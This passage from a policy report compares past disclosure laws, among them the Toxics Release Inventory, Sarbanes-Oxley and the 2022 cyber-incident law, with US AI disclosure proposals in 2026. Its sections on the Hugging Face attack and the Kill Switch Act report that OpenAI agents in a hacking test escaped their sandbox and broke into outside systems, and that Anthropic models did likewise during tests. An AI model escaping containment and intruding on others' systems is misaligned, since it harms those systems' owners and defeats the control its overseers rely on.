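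The inventory had little to do with the accident that made it possible, because an annual total of mostly routine pollution would not have warned anyone in Bhopal about a sudden leak. The inventory's supporters used the political opportunity the accident created to address a related problem they already wanted to solve.

They also had to compromise, since manufacturers and President Reagan's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the reporting requirement. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, lists the concessions. The law covered a limited number of chemicals and companies. Companies could estimate their releases and change how they made the estimates without notice. They had to report only the weight of each chemical, not how toxic it was or how many people it reached.

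The law's first results surprised even its supporters. Before the first reports appeared, some large companies promised to cut their toxic pollution by up to 90%. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that when the EPA published the national figures in 1989, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the first day. Within ten years, reported releases had fallen by half, and federal officials were calling the inventory one of the country's most effective environmental measures.

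Researchers dispute how much of this improvement was real and how much of it came from disclosure. Fung and colleagues set out several problems:

- Some companies reported lower releases because they had changed their estimates or definitions.
- Studies of reported lead and nitric acid emissions found inaccuracies.
- Companies sometimes switched to chemicals that were no less toxic.
- Congress and regulators used the data to write stricter rules, which may account for part of the decline.

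Weight is a poor measure of danger. A factory that replaced 1,000 pounds of one chemical with 100 pounds of another 50 times as toxic would report a 90% reduction, although the total toxicity of its releases would have risen fivefold. No comparable national figures exist from before 1987 either, so nobody can tell whether releases were already falling.

Most residents seem to have paid little attention to the reports. One study found almost no effect on house prices, and another found an effect only for homes that were expensive or very close to a factory. Fung and colleagues rate the inventory as moderately effective, which seems fair. Its readers were mostly regulators, journalists and executives who did not want their company at the top of a list. This is encouraging for AI disclosure, since few members of the public would read a technical report on a model.

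### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after its executives had hidden huge losses in partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. An employee, Sherron Watkins, had warned the chairman about the accounts that August. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company, and Andersen staff destroyed documents as investigators approached. Enron employees lost their retirement savings. The scandal therefore had both victims and proof that people had known about the hidden losses.

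Even so, it took a second scandal after Enron to produce the law. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, and a stricter one moved slowly through the Senate. Then, on 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

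The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and restricted the consulting work that auditors could do for companies they audited. It also created a board to oversee auditors. Section 404, the most expensive to comply with, required managers to report on how well their company's internal controls prevented accounting errors and fraud, and required an outside auditor to check that report.

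The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had estimated that the internal-control reports would cost the average company about $90,000 a year. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, 217 companies put their average first-year costs at $4.36 million. This comparison exaggerates the SEC's error, because the surveyed companies were much larger than average, but *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* also reports that later estimates were many times the SEC's figure.

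Small companies had the strongest complaint, because the cost of an audit does not shrink in proportion to the company. The government gradually exempted many of them from the auditor's check:

- The SEC repeatedly postponed it for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares.
- Congress made that exemption permanent in 2010, in the same law with which it responded to the next financial crisis.
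- In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years.
- In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with revenue below $100 million.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had survived almost intact. Its costs had fallen over time, and people who worked with company accounts thought the accounts had become more reliable. But the research was not enough to show whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs.

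An AI audit law could follow the same path. Companies near the threshold would have the best case for an exemption, and legislators could grant one without giving up much, because the largest developers would remain covered.

### Why some disclosure laws improve and others decay

Fung and colleagues studied 18 disclosure policies, 15 American and three international. They chose fairly mature policies with important consequences, drawn from different fields and already evaluated by other researchers. They read the legislative history of each, interviewed people who used or supplied the information, and drew on hundreds of studies. They judged in detail whether disclosure under eight American policies had changed behaviour as legislators intended.

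| Policy | Effectiveness | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High | Investors use the figures, and managers watch how investors react |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | High | Diners see the grade at the door |
| Mortgage lending by race, gender and income | High | Community groups and regulators can put pressure on banks that want to merge |
| Nutrition labels | Moderate | Some shoppers use them, but others ignore or misread them |
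| Toxic releases | Moderate | Regulators and some companies responded, but most residents did not |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderate | Employers used the information to choose suppliers more than workers used it to protect themselves |
| Heart-surgery death rates in New York and Pennsylvania | Low | Patients found the figures hard to use when choosing a surgeon |
| Advance notice of plant closures | Low | The company has already made its decision |

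Laws written in a crisis have been called "half-baked compromises". Support is strongest just after the crisis and then fades, while the companies that have to disclose still have a strong reason to lobby. James Q. Wilson described this imbalance between concentrated costs and diffuse benefits.

A law improves, in their terms, if it comes to cover more of the problem, the information becomes more accurate and more people use it. Two kinds of support make this likely. The first comes from organised groups that use the information, such as the community groups that compare banks' lending records. The second comes from companies that gain from disclosure. Some food manufacturers came to support national nutrition labels because they wanted to sell healthier products or to avoid different labels in every state. Companies seldom take this position until a law exists or looks inevitable.

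In 1959, after Senate hearings on corruption, Congress passed a law requiring labour unions to publish their finances. Until 2000, a member who wanted to see a report had to visit a government office or order a copy by post, and a single form could run to more than 100 pages. Members rarely asked for better reports, unions did not want to supply them, and the law hardly changed for four decades.

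AI disclosure already has some support from companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic want a national rule. It has fewer organised users than financial disclosure does. Researchers and advocacy groups read what developers publish, but no group depends on the reports for its business as investors depend on company accounts.

The study covers only information that companies have to make public, so its findings apply better to published safety plans than to confidential reports.

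### The cyber-incident law of 2022

Congress has already passed a law on confidential incident reports, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, but its history is discouraging. Congress passed it in response to concerns raised by two major attacks, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

In 2020 hackers used software from SolarWinds to enter several federal agencies. The government learned of the break-in largely because a security company, FireEye, found the hackers in its own network and chose to disclose it. In May 2021 criminals forced the operator of the Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel supply for the East Coast. The acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told senators that the company had not contacted CISA directly.

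Congress dropped a requirement to report cyber incidents from the annual defence bill in December 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine the following February, which raised fears of cyberattacks on American infrastructure, and President Biden signed the requirement into law less than three weeks later. The law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

The duties have still not taken effect, because Congress left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the law would cover. CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would have applied to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Industry and members of Congress objected that this was too broad, and it is not clear how CISA will respond, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. Companies also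 have to judge whether an incident is "substantial", which depends on the facts of each case.

CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final CIRCIA rule, and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the review was still pending and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. CISA does not appear to have published the rule by early December. National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

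The other two laws took effect much faster, largely because Congress had settled more of the details.

| Law | Signed | First major reporting duty | What Congress settled in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | July 2002 | August 2002 | It applied to companies that already reported to the SEC |
| Toxics Release Inventory | October 1986 | July 1988 | The industries, chemicals and quantities |
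| Cyber-incident law | March 2022 | None by November 2026 | The deadlines, but not exactly who must report or what |

The cyber law also covers far more kinds of organisation, so some delay was probably unavoidable. But Congress passed it within weeks of the invasion and postponed the most contentious questions until public attention had moved on. By then, those who would have to comply with the proposed rule were the most likely to comment on it.

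California, New York and Illinois avoided this problem by defining AI incidents in their statutes. A fixed definition may leave out new kinds of incident, but companies must report the incidents it covers while an agency considers whether to widen the definition.

### Disasters without disclosure laws

Researchers chose all of these cases knowing that a law had followed, which weakens them as evidence. Suppose 100 disasters occur and five lead to disclosure laws. Someone who studied only those five laws would find a disaster behind each one and might conclude that disasters produce disclosure laws, although 95 of the 100 did not. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that their 18 cases are not a random sample.

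Disclosure rules can also appear without a crisis. The same researchers counted 133 new federal rules of this kind between 1996 and 2005, some on subjects as routine as serving sizes on food labels. Many of them refined older laws, which suggests that a crisis matters more for the first law in a field than for later changes.

Medical errors are the clearest case of enormous harm that did not lead to a federal disclosure law. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a respected advisory body, reported that mistakes in American hospitals killed at least 44,000 patients a year and recommended a reporting system. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* describes how associations of doctors and hospitals opposed publishing each hospital's serious errors, partly because they feared lawsuits. Large employers, which paid for much of the care and could have pushed for a law, instead set up their own groups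 to change hospital practices. The deaths also happened one at a time in thousands of places, so the public had no single event to remember.

A crisis does not always produce a federal disclosure law, even when a company is known to have withheld information. The credit-reporting company Equifax discovered in July 2017 that hackers had obtained personal data, and it waited almost six weeks to tell the public. The breach affected about 147 million people. Congress gave consumers the right to freeze their credit files for free but passed no general law on notifying victims. Most states already had such laws, and the last two without one, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in 2018. Legislators had argued for years over whether a federal law should replace the state laws, and supporters of a federal AI law are now divided over the same question.

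### A crisis that increased secrecy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agencies removed thousands of pages about health and safety risks from their websites. According to Fung and colleagues, the pages included accident reports and emergency plans for factories that handled dangerous materials. Bhopal had persuaded Congress that people living near a chemical plant should know its risks, but seventeen years later officials feared that terrorists would use the same kind of information to choose a target.

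The Bush administration had already begun to restrict public access to government information before the September 11 attacks, for instance by refusing to name the energy executives who had advised Vice President Dick Cheney. But the attacks gave officials a security argument that few politicians wanted to oppose. In 2002 Congress also created a programme that shields information about critical infrastructure from public release when companies submit it voluntarily. CISA still uses the programme for voluntary incident reports.

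Whether a crisis leads to openness or secrecy therefore depends partly on what people think caused it. If an AI model caused a disaster after its developer had hidden a worrying test result, legislators would probably demand disclosure. If terrorists had learned how to misuse the model from a published report, legislators would be more likely to restrict what developers could publish. In either case, developers could still report confidentially to officials.

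### Haste and overreach

Laws passed in a crisis can also be bad. Roberta Romano, a law professor, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) that several parts of the act, including the limits on auditors' consulting work, were old proposals that existing research did not support. Their supporters had found a moment when hardly anyone would vote no. Kingdon's account implies that this will happen often, because a proposal written before a crisis may not address what caused it.

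Robert Higgs raised a broader objection in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that American governments take on new powers during wars and depressions and give back only some of them afterwards, so each crisis leaves the state larger. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed for the Korean War and which President Biden later used to demand reports from AI developers, fits his argument.

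Higgs worries that emergency powers last too long, while Fung and colleagues worry that disclosure laws fade too soon. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on who has to disclose. Companies can hire lobbyists to win exemptions, but people with little political influence cannot. After a murder in Seattle in 1988, Washington State required the authorities to tell residents where released sex offenders lived, and legislators widened the law repeatedly over the next 15 years. Under such laws, some residents have harassed offenders and, in a few cases, murdered them.

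AI developers are more like the companies than the offenders, so a law on AI disclosure is more likely to weaken over time than to expand uncontrollably. A sunset clause, which ends a law unless the legislature renews it, would guard against the danger Higgs describes, but it would also give the industry a fixed date to end the law by blocking its renewal. A compulsory review after a few years would be safer, because the law would stay in force if legislators could not agree on changes.

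### When a crisis should lead to a lasting law

These cases suggest that a crisis is most likely to produce a durable disclosure law under seven conditions:

1. The event harms people the public can identify, and there is proof that someone withheld a warning.
2. The public does not blame openness for the harm.
3. Advocates have a draft ready that specifies who must report and what.
4. Legislators can agree on which existing laws the new one would replace.
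5. Companies already have the missing facts or can collect them cheaply, and outsiders can check them.
6. An organised group has a use for the reports after the news coverage ends.
7. Some of the companies covered expect to gain from the law.

The first four mainly help a law pass, and the other three help it last, although a good draft does both. The cyber-incident law passed easily and then stalled because its draft left too much undecided. The union law did not meet the last two. Sarbanes-Oxley met nearly all seven and was weakened mainly where the reports were expensive to produce.

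The list of seven conditions comes from a handful of mostly American cases, so it may fit those cases better than future ones. The list would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if a crisis met all seven conditions and produced no law, or if a law that met few of them lasted for decades.

The sixth condition is the hardest for confidential AI reports to meet, because journalists, investors and researchers will not defend reports they never see. The agency that receives the reports may be their only regular user, and a new president can change that agency's priorities. A detailed annual public summary would give outsiders information they could use and a reason to object if the reports stopped.

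## Which measures became acceptable after the AI incidents of 2026

Researchers who study disclosure laws usually start with a law and look for the crisis that led to it. The AI incidents of 2026 allow a fairer test, because Congress had passed no general AI disclosure law by early December and nobody knows whether it will. If the incidents made previously rejected measures acceptable, those measures should have gained support after July, when AI agents attacked another company. Support for measures that already had sponsors in June needs another explanation.

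### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems that run Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into three organisations' systems during tests.

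The companies decided how much of this to reveal. According to MeriTalk, House Democrats wrote to both companies on 10 August to ask for more information, and 23 of them complained that Anthropic had "yet to release the relevant logs". Nineteen members also asked for public hearings with the two chief executives. The attack injured nobody, so Congress had no victims to call as witnesses, unlike after most of the disasters that led to earlier disclosure laws.

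### What politicians had accepted by June

In February the White House was still trying to stop state AI laws. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, unseated a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

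Attitudes in Washington changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unusual hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. Some even considered compulsory licences. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed and wrote that Mythos was her reason.

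The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June, provided for published safety plans, incident reports, outside reviews twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day. IAPP's *A View from DC* points out that the reviews built on the audits in the Illinois bill, SB 315. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also proposed an incident-reporting bill in June. Both proposals came before the attack on Hugging Face.

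Much of the public also wanted more AI regulation before any attack. In an Annenberg survey from earlier in the year, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

Not all states moved towards stricter rules. In May, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although an industry group had asked him to veto it. The same month, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one based on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

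### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The table compares the two versions. It draws on two summaries from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), and on Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

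| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with further duties above $10 billion; both groups must also pass a revenue test |
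| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Outside review | Compliance and adequacy, twice a year, for every large developer | Compliance every year; adequacy at least twice a year, for the biggest spenders only |
| Power to halt a model | None | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting breaches of federal AI law | No section |
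| State laws | Overrides laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Overrides duties on developers in three areas, with no end date in the summary |

The July bill is tougher in several ways, but probably few of them resulted from the attack. New York and Illinois had already chosen a 72-hour deadline, and the June draft already included fines of $1 million a day. Under either version, a 100-day breach could cost a company $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation in California.

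The July bill's summary also no longer has an equivalent of CAISI's $100 million a year, although that money may have gone into one of the other bills. Dropping the whistleblower section mattered less than it seems. Bullock points out that the June version protected only people who reported a breach of the law, and that California, where most of the relevant employees live, already protects them. The section would not have helped an engineer who reported a dangerous but legal experiment.

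The bill also has two technical weaknesses. Officials could raise its computing threshold of 10^26 operations but could not lower it to keep up with more efficient training. Reviewers would also have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model were worth $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were below 2%, but no existing test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance. The June draft gave reviewers a similar task, so legislators can require assessments that no one can make even when no crisis is rushing them.

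### The new power to halt a model

The emergency power is the biggest addition. It would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An outside reviewer who reaches that conclusion has to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order against the model's development, release or internal use. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
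3. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
4. The company can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would need a judge's order before acting. Here the Secretary could act first and defend the decision later, which is faster but easier to abuse. A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million a day.

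The attack probably did not prompt this power, although the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement. The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) carries a time stamp from the morning of 22 July, and the sponsors had been revising it for seven weeks. The procedure is also too detailed to have been drafted overnight.

The June directive that made Anthropic switch off two models is a more likely source. Bullock wrote soon afterwards that officials had scrambled to use legal powers never designed for AI and had denied the company due process. The July bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like an attempt to prevent a repeat of the directive.

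The attack gave the sponsors a better argument for a bill they had already largely written. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office.

The AI Kill Switch Act is more closely connected to the attack. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on the same day. It would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. California had dropped a similar duty when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. The duty's return in a bill with a Republican co-sponsor is the best evidence that the attack made a previously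 rejected measure more acceptable.

The Kill Switch Act might not cover the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act's definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the act applies to systems a company offers to others, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the attack as a loss of control. But OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July and announced it the next day, so a 72-hour deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure.

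### From August to October

California enacted the only new statutes on frontier AI oversight in this period that came close to requiring disclosure. The laws, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, organise a supply of auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on 16 September to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. The House did not pass any. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

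The administration preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but they face no penalty if they break that promise. The accord left room for future regulation, though Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press.

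Still, the accord asks for outside auditors. Seven months earlier, the White House had fought a Utah bill that required companies to publish safety plans but did not require auditors, calling it "unfixable." The White House may have objected mainly to a state making the rule, but it now wanted auditors inside the same companies. On 9 October its task force went further and told developers to report incidents immediately, though it named no penalty.

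### The bargain over state laws

Obernolte wanted preemption of state laws in return for new federal duties. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states objected that the industry would use the June draft's preemption clause to challenge state laws in court. Bullock agreed that judges would probably read the clause broadly. He thought it could override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child abuse images, and perhaps state rules on chatbots for children. He called the draft the best federal plan so far but concluded that, as written, it would do more harm than good.

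The July bill narrowed the clause to three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and decide how their own agencies buy and use AI. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office chose which reactions to publish, but several of the groups it quoted had criticised the draft or asked for changes.

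The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for compulsory audits, liked the bill but worried about timing. Under the July text, developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety plan, and officials would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. If the bill overrode state laws on the day it passed, California could lose its safety-plan requirement for a year and its incident reports for six months.

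Bullock argues that a federal law could strengthen oversight of auditors and developers, a case that does not depend on uniform rules. Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, and the statute gives no state agency explicit power to set detailed standards. He expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble. Under a federal law, the Commerce Department could license auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences. It could also demand better safety plans from companies such as xAI, whose plan he describes as barebones. This is a good argument for adding federal powers but not for removing state ones, because federal licensing could exist alongside the Illinois audit.

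Trahan moved towards that position after the midterm elections. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill under which the federal rules would be a floor, so states could keep more protective laws. Officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department would oversee the system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

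The outline does not specify who decides whether a state law is more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but fine violators only $100,000. A company could argue that the low fine made the state law weaker, while the state could argue that the short deadline made it stronger. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text, which might settle this.

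A floor also gives the industry less. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. But companies have a real interest in following one set of rules, which a floor would not provide. Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she may go ahead without him.

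The election gave Democrats a reason to hold out for more. Suppose they value a law with a floor at 10, the July bargain at 6 and no federal law at 4, because the state laws would survive. If they wait and have a chance p of winning the floor, the value of waiting is:

10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

Waiting is better than the July bargain when p is above one-third. A party in the minority might put p at 10% and take the bargain, while a party about to control both houses might put it at 40% and wait. These invented numbers show how an election can make a stronger law more likely but also delay any law. Rebecca Kern, a reporter on technology policy, made a similar prediction before Congress returned, according to Broadband Breakfast.

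### Support for each measure

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, surveys the proposals. The table lists the main ones beside measures that are already required by law or taken voluntarily.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Supporters | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published plans and release reports | Law in three states; in the FRONTIER Act | The largest developers, safety groups and members of both parties | Disagreement over state laws |
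| Incident reports | Law in three states; a federal demand with no stated penalty | As above | Disagreement over state laws |
| Outside audits | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028; voluntary under the accord | AVERI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors | Some trade groups fear for trade secrets |
| Government tests before release | Voluntary | Senator Mark Warner and others | The White House prefers cooperation |
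| Examiners inside companies | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI | Senator Mark Kelly | Companies control access |
| Power to halt a model | In two House bills | Lieu, Moran and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors | Neither bill has reached the floor |
| Renewable federal charters | An outline | Representative Pramila Jayapal | It would restructure the industry |
| Ban or pause | Bills in both houses | Sanders, Casar and Representative Ro Khanna | Trump opposes slowing the industry |

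Support falls as a measure takes more control away from the developer. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already backed disclosure, transparency and outside audits. NetChoice, a trade group, generally supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

Jayapal's plan goes much further than the FRONTIER Act. Companies would need a federal charter every ten years, and Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would go through tests in isolated government facilities. Inspectors could order a shutdown.

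The ban on superintelligence would be hard to apply. The bill defines superintelligence partly as the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July, and developers already use AI in their research. A court might have to decide whether existing models qualify, depending on how many of the bill's criteria a model has to meet. Khanna also plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who release unauthorised systems.

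A law temporarily stopping all frontier development would be harder to pass than the reporting rules Congress already has in draft. A new campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants such a pause, and its director argues that it would give Congress time to write good laws, but Congress would have to pass the pause law first.

### Rules for governments' own systems

The main federal bills would reveal very little about what governments' own AI can do. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, as the state laws do. The act applies to entities that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, which would probably leave out a federal laboratory that trained a model for secret work. The June draft ordered a study of whether officials pressured AI companies over speech, but that study concerns censorship rather than the capabilities of government AI.

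Congress may learn more through investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that 27 House Democrats wrote to 12 contractors to ask how the Department of Homeland Security uses their products. The letters concern surveillance, so the replies would not show whether a military or intelligence agency has a model that can hack into power stations.

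### Competing explanations

Demonstrated capability best explains when Washington began to act. Trahan said on 9 June that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). The White House had signed its testing order a week before. Mythos had harmed no one by then, but its test results had changed some minds by showing officials that a model could find serious flaws in American software.

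Company support helps explain which measures got furthest. Kern says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, so a federal bill modelled on them would meet less resistance. Every state provision that the FRONTIER Act copies had already come through that process. Company support explains less about the emergency power and almost nothing about the bans.

The midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The results could not have caused anything that happened before November, but they are probably why Trahan changed her position on state laws.

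Anger over data centres is easy to confuse with concern about dangerous models. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so it can't show how many of those voters cared about disclosure. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Politicians seem to have understood the anger as a demand for cheaper power. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits for large projects that would also protect households from data centres' electricity costs, while the FRONTIER Act had not had a committee hearing.

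Employees' warnings have so far produced only statements. The day after Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their unreleased models, Senator Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies, now", and Sanders called for a pause. Senator Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to leave the issue until next year. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes only senators who are Democrats or vote with them. Trahan had already published her outline five days before the Axios report.

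The attack on Hugging Face therefore probably had less effect than its prominence in the debate suggests. It strengthened the case for shutting models down and made voluntary promises look inadequate, and OpenAI later called for mandatory rules. But most of the disclosure measures were already in state laws or the June draft. Still, the record doesn't rule out that those measures would have lost attention over the summer without the attack.

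### Arguments against moving quickly

Speaker Johnson wants safeguards "without smothering the whole marketplace with red tape". Trump sees the AI industry as vital to competition with China and to the stock market. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses these concerns by exempting small companies, which its Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised.

Some people who want strict rules also advise against haste. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" because states have often acted when Congress did not. Bullock worries about locking in a law written in 2026. As models become more dangerous, states may want rules that no legislature would pass today, and a broad preemption clause would block those rules until Congress replaced the law, which might not happen for many years.

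If Congress delays a statute, officials will go on dealing with dangerous models case by case, as they did in June, with improvised powers and little explanation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the FRONTIER Act imperfect but wanted a bill that could pass this Congress. The sensible compromise is to pass the reporting duties soon and leave state laws in force until the federal system works. The largest developers would have to file some duplicate paperwork for a year or two, but they have the resources to do so.

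### The position in early December

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Neither appears to have happened by 4 December. Eleven other bills from the June package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the floor. The committee did hold a hearing on AI on 1 December, but it was about how AI improves American lives, according to the committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026).

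Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January, but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. House members have also formed an AI safety caucus. It has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to assess future incidents and advise Congress on them.

The annual defence bill was the most likely way to pass anything quickly, because Congress almost always approves one. The negotiations Lau and colleagues describe were about exports of AI chips, not reports on AI models. In late October the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive had a close relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. Within about a month, the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, and the Commerce Department had tightened its own rules.

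Chip controls advanced further in the month after that scandal than disclosure rules had in the four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The chip bills were ready and could be attached to a large bill, and their supporters could present them as a defence against China. The rivalry with China has mostly been an argument against disclosure rules.

A disclosure law would still be hard to pass in the new Congress. If all 56 Democratic senators supported it, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Overriding a veto would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and, if all 259 House Democrats voted to override, 31 in the House. Lawmakers also disagree about whether to create special committees on AI, and some incoming House chairs are lobbying against them to protect their own authority.

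From 3 January, Democrats will be able to compel disclosure without a new law by using their committees to subpoena companies, which requires neither 60 senators nor the president's signature. They could demand the logs that members asked for in August. But a committee has to know what to ask for, so subpoenas work better for incidents that are already public than for abilities that a company has found in an unreleased model and kept secret.
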